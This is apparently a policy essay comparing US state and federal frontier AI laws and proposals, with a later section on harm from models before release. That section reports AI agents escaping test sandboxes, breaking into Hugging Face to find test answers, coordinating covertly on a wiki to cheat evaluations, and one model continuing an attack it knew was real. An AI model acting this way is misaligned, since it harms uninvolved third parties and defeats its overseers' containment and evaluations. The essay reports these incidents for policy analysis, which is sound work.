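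Duties that apply to the company can cover periods that a rule tied to one moment misses. A review before release does little about a model that the company's researchers have already been using for six months, and a permit to train may not cover what they do with the model afterwards. Company-level duties also avoid much of the objection to SB 1047's early duties, because a company can explain how it secures and tests its models without knowing what the next one will be able to do.

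Anthropic gave a different reason for endorsing California's law. Several large developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but it warned that without a legal requirement they could face growing incentives to cut back. It also approved of exempting start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, similarly said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

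The drawback is that no official can influence whether a training run starts. These laws also affect newcomers late, because a company is not covered until it starts training a very large model.

### How a company gets the status

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 covered any developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. SB 53 as enacted also counts computation that the developer intends to use, so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run.

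A company still planning its first frontier training run has no duties yet. Once the run starts, a small developer may still have none until it releases the model or has a reportable incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, theft of a model's weights would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so a theft during training could lead to the company's first report. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as an injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

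A company that already has a safety framework, however, must follow the framework's security and testing rules from the day it starts its next training run, because the framework covers all its frontier models. SB 1047 would have had much the same effect by requiring safeguards before each run. Most companies able to train the next leading model have already trained a very large one, so the gap for first runs matters mainly for well-funded newcomers.

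### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly committee called it a "light-touch approach" because it relies on transparency. It sets no particular standard for a company's safety plan, and it omits SB 1047's proposed requirement that a company be able to shut a model down.

Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. In California, these are frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The three states require much the same contents: the levels of risk at which the company will act, how it will reduce those risks, how it protects its model weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any major change within 30 days.

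SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A company can publish the report on launch day, so outsiders may have no chance to object before the model is available.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
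|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report at release | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Large developers |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Large developers | Large developers |
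| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule they chose. The enacted law instead requires them to send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months. This gives officials some knowledge of unreleased models, but the summaries depend on what the company decides to assess.

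Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). It published the plan on 19 December 2025 and wrote that under the law a company's commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change.

Massachusetts may be the next state to adopt frontier AI rules. In September 2026, a conference committee was working on a bill with such rules, which Anthropic supported, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI objected to the AI provisions and suggested a requirement closer to Illinois's.

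### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its frontier AI rules as a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month.

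The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives, has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report at release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Published framework, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
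| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A company must pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier and need no framework, which is odd for a law concerned with internal use.

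A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computation to build an equally dangerous model. If that model fell below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### What would be due within 90 days

A large developer would have to publish its framework within 90 days of first qualifying, or within a year of the law's enactment if that is later. For example, several years after enactment, a company that already meets the financial tests might start its first run above the threshold on 1 March. If it qualifies that day, its framework is due by 30 May. A 100-day run would end on 9 June, so the company could do nearly all of its training before publishing a framework.

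The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The bill doesn't list decisions about starting or continuing training, although the Under Secretary could add requirements.

Registration comes closer to a duty before training. After the same 90 days, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model, in whole or in part" unless it had a current disclosure statement and had paid a fee. The statement, renewed every year, would give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It would not cover planned training runs, so a registered company could start a new run without telling anyone.

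The fine for developing a model without registering would be $10,000 a day, which is trivial compared with the cost of training. But the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. In principle, a company could have to stop a training run because it hadn't registered, even if nobody was concerned about the model.

### Outside verification

Very large developers would need a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. It would have to be independent of the AI industry and have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including those for internal use.

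The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could justify a greater risk. This test is more demanding than an audit of whether a company follows its own plan. It is also hard to apply, because an inspector would have to weigh, for example, likely medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death.

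If the inspector recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The inspector would then give an opinion on that response, and the company would send the Under Secretary a report within 30 days of the original assessment. The bill does not expressly require the company to make the recommended changes. But if the inspector found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could order the work to stop.

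### State laws the bill would override

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets. A state might argue that an existing obligation is not "new", but the sponsors plainly intend to displace those laws.

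The second area also includes any state requirement for approval or registration as a condition of training, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not require permits for training on those grounds, and California probably could not revive SB 1047's requirements for a published protocol and audits. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

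The override of state law would apply immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. During that year, a company might not have to keep a framework under either state or federal law. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until the federal duty began.

### Suspension orders under section 8

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger would have to be present or impending, and a single incident would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. Qualifying causes would include a model helping with a weapon, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

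The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 June. The company would have until 11 June to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. If the company requested one on the last day, the Secretary could take until 11 July to decide. The Secretary would then have to issue a final order by 16 July or let the suspension lapse. A final order issued on 16 July would expire on 14 October.

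Until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose the use of a model for six weeks on one official's decision. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The model would normally stay suspended during the case. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

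The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this rule, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have been unenforceable if it was based on such a risk. But the rule would cover only restrictions imposed for that reason, so officials could try to avoid it by citing another, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

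### Whether a half-trained model is covered

Section 8 covers "development", but the bill's definitions make it unclear how early the Secretary could act. A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company halfway through its first large run could argue that its model meets neither definition.

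Two parts of the bill, however, suggest that unfinished models also count as frontier models. The definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. That wording would add very little if only finished models counted. The registration rule also covers developing a model "in part".

The computation threshold is easier to meet than the commerce requirement. A planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cross the 10^26 threshold halfway through. If the developer's engineers were also using an early version of the model to write code for a product, the model would probably be in commercial use too, and a court could well uphold a suspension. A suspension would be much harder to defend if training had used only 10^25 operations and nobody had used the model yet.

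The same uncertainty affects when the 90-day period begins. If the company in the earlier example became a frontier developer only when its model passed 10^26 operations, on about 20 April, its framework would not be due until 19 July, nearly six weeks after training ended. Congress could remove this uncertainty by counting the computation a developer intends to use, as California does.

Even with clearer definitions, section 8 would be poorly suited to stopping a training run before it started, because the Secretary would have to show that a model that did not yet exist could cause an imminent catastrophe. The strongest basis for stopping a run would be an order against an earlier model. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, that order would also cover any later model trained substantially on the earlier one's outputs or weights. For example, if the Secretary suspended development of a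 model that was helping to build its successor, the company could not lawfully train the successor substantially on that model's answers while the order lasted. The rule covering later models has no compute threshold of its own.

### A shutdown requirement in the AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as well. It revives SB 1047's proposal to require a shutdown capability, but mainly for AI services that already have customers.

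The bill covers systems whose training and other development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would need to be able to stop the system from answering, cut off particular users and shut the system down. The Homeland Security Secretary could update these definitions by rule.

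The Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Incidents include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The harm thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the Secretary could not act as early, because a serious warning would not be enough. The bill excludes events during structured testing, so a company whose model escaped from a test might argue that the exclusion applied.

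A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, without the 45-day wait possible under the FRONTIER Act.

The bill does little about training. An unreleased model has no revenue from the previous year, so on a literal reading the bill would not cover it, even if its developer has billions in sales. The shutdown duty also lists stopping a system from answering but, unlike SB 1047, doesn't mention stopping a training run.

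### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million to determine which companies it covers, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it calls for outside evaluators and would override state laws such as SB 53. It differs from that act mainly in who can halt a model, since the draft would let courts do so.

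Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model's release or use. The court could block a model for 45 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the harm would have to be foreseeable and imminent and meet roughly the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. No other agency could suspend a model.

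The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026, in Transformer). It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. He also thought the draft would probably make court orders against models harder to get than they are now, because it would limit what state courts and legislatures could do.

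The evaluators also drew criticism. They could certify themselves, without a licence, and accept payment from the developer as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act's licensing would make it harder to compete this way.

Hashim found that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security, failed containment and AI that automates AI research, all of which are important before release. But Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

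Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, having lost its best models in June because of a letter that gave no details. A court hearing would protect any developer from that kind of treatment. But requiring the government to win in court first could be dangerous if a model was already attacking computers, and judges would have to settle technical questions without relying on the department's expertise. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act quickly in an emergency but then keeps the company out of court for too long. A short emergency order, followed within days by a court hearing, would address both problems.

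Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft was a translation of the company's existing policy ideas and had been shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* as saying that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz thought this answered the smaller complaints without acknowledging the main one.

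### Prospects in Congress

Neither House bill is known to have passed either chamber by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Anthropic's draft has no known sponsor.

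A Senate bill seemed to have better prospects for a time. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw a proposal by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had nearly proposed it, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The two House bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless they become law first.

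## The case for regulating uses and harms instead of training

Most of the rules described so far place duties on a developer before its model has hurt anyone. Many American free-market groups would prefer the law to regulate what people do with AI rather than its training and release. If a bank's lending model discriminates, the bank is responsible under lending laws. If a developer's carelessness injures someone, the victim can sue.

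Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, put much of this view into a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It describes tort law, under which people can sue those whose carelessness harmed them, as "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a technology that changes quickly. A court can compare a developer's conduct with what careful companies did at the time, so the standard can rise without a new law. Ball also wants courts to consider who had "material control" of a system, meaning the technical ability and legal authority to direct or change it where the harm occurred. A company that runs its model as a service would often have that control, but one that published the weights a year earlier might not.

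Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that existing agencies should enforce existing laws before Congress adds more. Ball's statute would instead require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research in the past 36 months to publish a safety framework, with criteria for stopping a training run and controls over who could authorise one. The company would choose the criteria, but the duty would still affect training.

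### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

The best argument against relying on liability is that a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to train a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million, because a court could take at most $10 billion from it. A safeguard that costs $50 million and halves the risk would save society $500 million on average but save the company only $5 million. A company thinking only of its liability would not buy it.

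Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harms whose damages it could not pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer could insist on safeguards, but insurers cannot pay unlimited claims either. Liability may work well for ordinary harms, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot, because a large developer can easily afford the damages. The problem arises with rare, enormous harms, the kind that most proposals for duties early in development address.

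Victims also have to prove what went wrong. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the record of a model's training is often the only evidence, and that only the developer has it. A court can't order a developer to hand over records it never kept. This supports requiring developers to keep records during training, which is a much lighter requirement than a permit.

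### A model with no fixed use

Before a general-purpose model is trained, nobody knows whether its customers will want it to write emails, screen job applicants or look for software flaws. A regulator reviewing the model at that stage therefore knows less about its purpose than an inspector examining a car's brakes knows about theirs. Governor Newsom relied partly on this point when he vetoed SB 1047.

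In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reply that some dangers do not depend on how a model is used. If a model learns during training to deceive people, it may do so in any setting, and its users will usually be unable to detect or fix the problem. The users may also be the victims, for example if the model blackmails them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators who regulate uses have to predict those uses, which is no easier than predicting what a model will be able to do.

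Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the ad. At least a dozen states had considered bills with the same basic framework.

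HB 1709 shows that a use-based law can burden far more companies than a law aimed at a few developers. But the bill was unusually broad, and a narrower one could avoid much of that burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified. Bias in hiring, for instance, depends heavily on how an employer uses a system, so a rule about hiring is an obvious way to address it.

### Small firms and the pace of research

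Opponents often argue that early rules protect the largest companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to R Street, a free-market think tank. Americans for Prosperity called Sam Altman's proposed licence a "regulatory moat" around firms like his own. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) worried that even the voluntary review created in June 2026 could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents, according to ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

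A high threshold would address much of the objection that regulation burdens small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that build frontier systems, and suggest covering those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. A start-up would have no duties under such a rule until its spending passed that level. The objection is stronger against permits, because a newcomer with little cash is less able to afford idle chips while officials decide.

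The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, complained in a 2019 statement that some policies were "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and would slow AI innovation. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball thinks rules shape later ones, so a premature rule could bring about the outcomes it was meant to prevent.

Some of those worst cases have become less hypothetical since 2019, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. The foundation's position also seems to have softened. When a 2026 draft bill proposed mandatory audits of large developers, the foundation's Center for Data Innovation responded with a statement titled *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance, but Must Get the Details Right* (2026).

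Ball's concern about premature rules remains a good reason to avoid writing technical standards into a statute. It is a weaker reason to oppose a notice requirement, since having to report a planned training run does not restrict how the developer builds the model.

### Rivals abroad

An American permit requirement would not bind laboratories in China. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, for the James Madison Institute, that Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order partly because he thought it threatened to slow innovation and cede the lead to China.

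Loesel argues that review before release would make the United States more like China. He describes China's registration of algorithms as a light requirement that officials gradually turned into a licence. He would rather have companies share new models with the Commerce Department voluntarily, a few weeks before release. He was writing in May 2026, and by the end of June the government had shown that it could apply heavy pressure under a nominally voluntary system.

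If Chinese companies already wait for officials before launching a chatbot, an American pre-launch review of similar length would not put American companies at much of a disadvantage. China requires no permit for training, however, so the argument from competition is stronger against American training permits. It also depends on the length of the delay, so it is stronger against a 60-day wait for a permit decision than against a notice with no waiting period.

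A government can require foreign developers to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market, as the EU does. This requirement doesn't affect models from foreign developers who stay out of that market.

### Thin evidence on cost and delay

Both sides rely mostly on forecasts and examples. Ball and Ramakrishnan give only a rough range for the number of frontier companies, as the Commerce Department did in 2024. Industry groups disputed the department's forecast that quarterly reports would take each company about 333 hours a year, but the rule never took effect, so nobody could check the forecast. There is no known comparable figure for a permit to train, and no known published study has measured what companies spend to comply with California's SB 53.

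Ball explains why delay might be expensive in his June 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. A developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so every week of waiting uses up part of that period. If the period is three months, the government's 12-day delay of GPT-5.6 would have used up about 13% of it. The company might lose less than 13% of the revenue, because some customers would buy later. A delay before training might cost less if competitors had to wait too, or more if it left expensive chips idle.

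The evidence on investment is weaker still. Americans for Prosperity warned that the EU's AI Act would damage AI development in Europe, and cited Benjamin Mueller of ITIF, who observed that few of the world's largest technology companies are European. That was already true before the Act passed, so it isn't evidence of the Act's effects.

Government has costs as well. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests models, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That money would also pay for other work, including writing voluntary standards and overseeing private auditors.

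### How Ball's view changed

Ball opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, according to Wiblin. In his June 2026 essay he went further and proposed that the government license private auditors to inspect the largest AI companies. He suggested that the government might even require a company to have the auditors' certification "in order to participate in the AI field". That would in effect license the company, though not each training run. He wrote that models are hard to regulate because companies make many of them and change them often, and that companies plan to use much of their computing power internally to automate AI research. A law governing customers' uses would miss much of that work.

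Ball's 2025 statute already covered risks from internal use, so this is less of a reversal than it might appear. He disclosed in the essay that he was going to work for OpenAI. The company has supported outside verification in general terms, but he presented the proposal as his own.

Not everyone who shares Ball's preference for markets agrees with him. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a response to an earlier post of his, objected to governing AI as one thing instead of a system with several layers: "Once those layers collapse, any risk can justify sweeping oversight." Separating the layers makes rules more precise, but some of the risks Ball describes arise inside the company that builds the model.

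### Development and use in the Great American AI Act

In American legislation, this debate is now partly a dispute over what states may regulate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. President Trump then called for a single federal standard instead of 50 state ones, according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets. In comments to regulators, ICLE has asked Congress to override conflicting state laws on the design, development and training of models.

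Obernolte and Trahan (2026) proposed a version of this in June in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 121 of their discussion draft would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a developer does before deployment, including setting training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still enforce general laws and regulate anything that happens at or after deployment, and people could still sue under the common law. The draft's definition of a developer closely follows the one in Ball's statute, which would have overridden state rules on development in only four areas, including pricing and discrimination.

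The draft would still regulate training. It would move the frontier rules to the federal level and require frameworks and audits much like those in the later FRONTIER Act. Those duties and the bar on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan's office lists several laws that the draft would replace or override. Most of the others in the table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's list, *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026).

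| State or local law | Subject | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier safety | Development; federal duties would replace them |
| AB 2013 (California) | Public summaries of training data | Development |
| SB 942 (California) | Marking AI-generated images, audio and video | Partly development, according to the sponsors |
| SB 243 (California) | Chatbots | Mostly use, but unclear if compliance requires retraining |
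| HB 3773 (Illinois), Local Law 144 (New York City) | AI in employment | Mostly use |
| General laws on civil rights, privacy and product liability | Any product or business | Unaffected |

AB 2013 illustrates the burden on small firms because it has no size threshold and applies to start-ups and open-source developers. SB 942 is harder to classify. It mainly affects companies whose models have at least a million monthly users, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*, so it looks like a rule about a product already in use. But the sponsors expect to override part of it.

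SB 53 has the opposite problem. The sponsors treat it as a law about development, but it also requires a report when a company releases a model, and California could argue that this duty applies "upon" deployment. The section is also unclear about internal use. It defines deployment as making a model "available for use" and doesn't say the user must be outside the company, whereas the draft's general definition requires a third party. A state might argue that it could still regulate a model once the developer's own staff were using it.

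ARI objects to the line itself, arguing that a company offering someone else's model cannot see the training data or change the weights, so a state that wants a chatbot to stop encouraging self-harm has to regulate the developer. This argument is persuasive where a fix requires retraining, but overstated, because the company can also filter the chatbot's answers or restrict who uses it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws.

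The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act replaced this general line with a list of subjects, so AB 2013 would probably survive that bill.

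## Can a model do serious harm before it is released?

The case for imposing duties on a developer before it is ready to launch a model depends on the harm the model could do before release. Someone might steal the weights, the developer's own use of the model might cause harm, or the model might act outside the environment where the developer trains or tests it. If a model can hurt people only after its release, a government loses little by waiting until the developer is ready to launch to impose those duties.

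In 2024, whether a model could do serious harm before release was mostly a matter of prediction. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Since then, models being tested at two leading developers have broken into other organisations' computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off safeguards used in its products and relied on a closed test environment to contain the models. Agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls this the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party by themselves.

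A research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and was already public (Fortune, 2026), but the version in the tests had fewer safeguards than the one customers used.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
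|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI trains the research model. Agents find ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and a team notices some of this in late May |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the hacking tests, and they decide not to stop them |
| 4–7 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
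| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model carried it out |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert in its own systems and finds the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and other credentials, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. The incident harmed companies that had nothing to do with the test, but the harm was far below what the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic.

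OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. It also concluded that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not applied that system to these tests. Both are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight. If they are roughly right, the model was more dangerous during testing than it would have been as a product.

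Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. The evidence about what the company knew in May therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

### Harm during training

There is little evidence of harm during training. In May, agents in training runs reached the internet without permission, and some used Hugging Face credentials already exposed online to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the May incident was connected to the July attack, and the May incident seems to have done little damage.

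Training still matters as a cause, since the model learned to cheat weeks before its cheating hurt anyone. OpenAI found that agents' attempts to probe the systems around them became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded these attempts.

These were reinforcement learning runs, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, often with tools. Such runs come after pre-training, when a model mostly learns to predict data and has little opportunity to act. The May events support a duty to contain and monitor models once they start using tools in training. They are weaker support for a permit before pre-training, because officials would decide well before the stage where the trouble began.

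### How often models leave their tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six runs, about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

Unlike in OpenAI's case, the cause was a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test machines connected to the internet while the models were told that they were in a simulation. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

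Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. That description is fair for the open connection, but less fair for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki for about two months to share tips on cheating in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters reported the incident. Meta has also disclosed a breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody in government knows how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past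 California's AI Law*.

This is awkward for laws that rely on testing before release, because a government that tests models for hacking ability has to run the kind of test that went wrong in July. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its conduct showed the need for the mandatory independent auditing in his bill. But OpenAI has since disclosed that its models went beyond their intended boundaries in tests by outside evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute. A law that requires such tests should also set security standards for whoever runs them.

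### Internal use and theft

Developers can use their best models for months before customers get them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but it was already testing a model from the same family on 19 July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), policy researchers Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

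METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI used in research. This suggests that models already do substantial work inside the company, but it isn't evidence of harm. Only a small number of people at OpenAI used the research model behind the July attack, so the incident is weak evidence about the risks of wider use by staff.

Internal use is a good reason to place duties on the company, such as regular reports on its unreleased models. A review tied to release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

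There is less public evidence of theft. In one recent case reported by Tom's Hardware, a contractor's employee allegedly let colleagues use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. The colleagues did not take the model's weights.

The risk of theft supports a duty like SB 1047's to have security in place before training, even if theft is uncommon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that lawmakers consider predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as harm that has already happened. This makes particular sense for theft, because the weights could already have been stolen by the time lawmakers have proof.

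### The larger record of harm after release

Most recorded harm from AI almost certainly involves released products, although no count of harms by stage of development is publicly known. Biased hiring tools and chatbots that encourage self-harm, for example, do their damage when people use them. For harms like these, a review at release or a lawsuit afterwards comes early enough, and requiring a permit to train the model would add little.

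However, the record is less complete for incidents before release, because they usually become public only if the developer finds and discloses them. After release, millions of people can notice what a product does. Anthropic found its three incidents by looking for them after OpenAI's announcement.

### What each law would have done in July

The table is based on the assumptions that the research model passed each law's compute threshold and that the proposals and repealed rules were in force.

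| Law or proposal | What OpenAI would have owed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's draft | A permit before training, with a plan to prevent escape | Possible halt in May |
| Chinese scholars' Model Law | A permit, if hacking models were on the list | Uncertain, since the conditions mostly concern the organisation |
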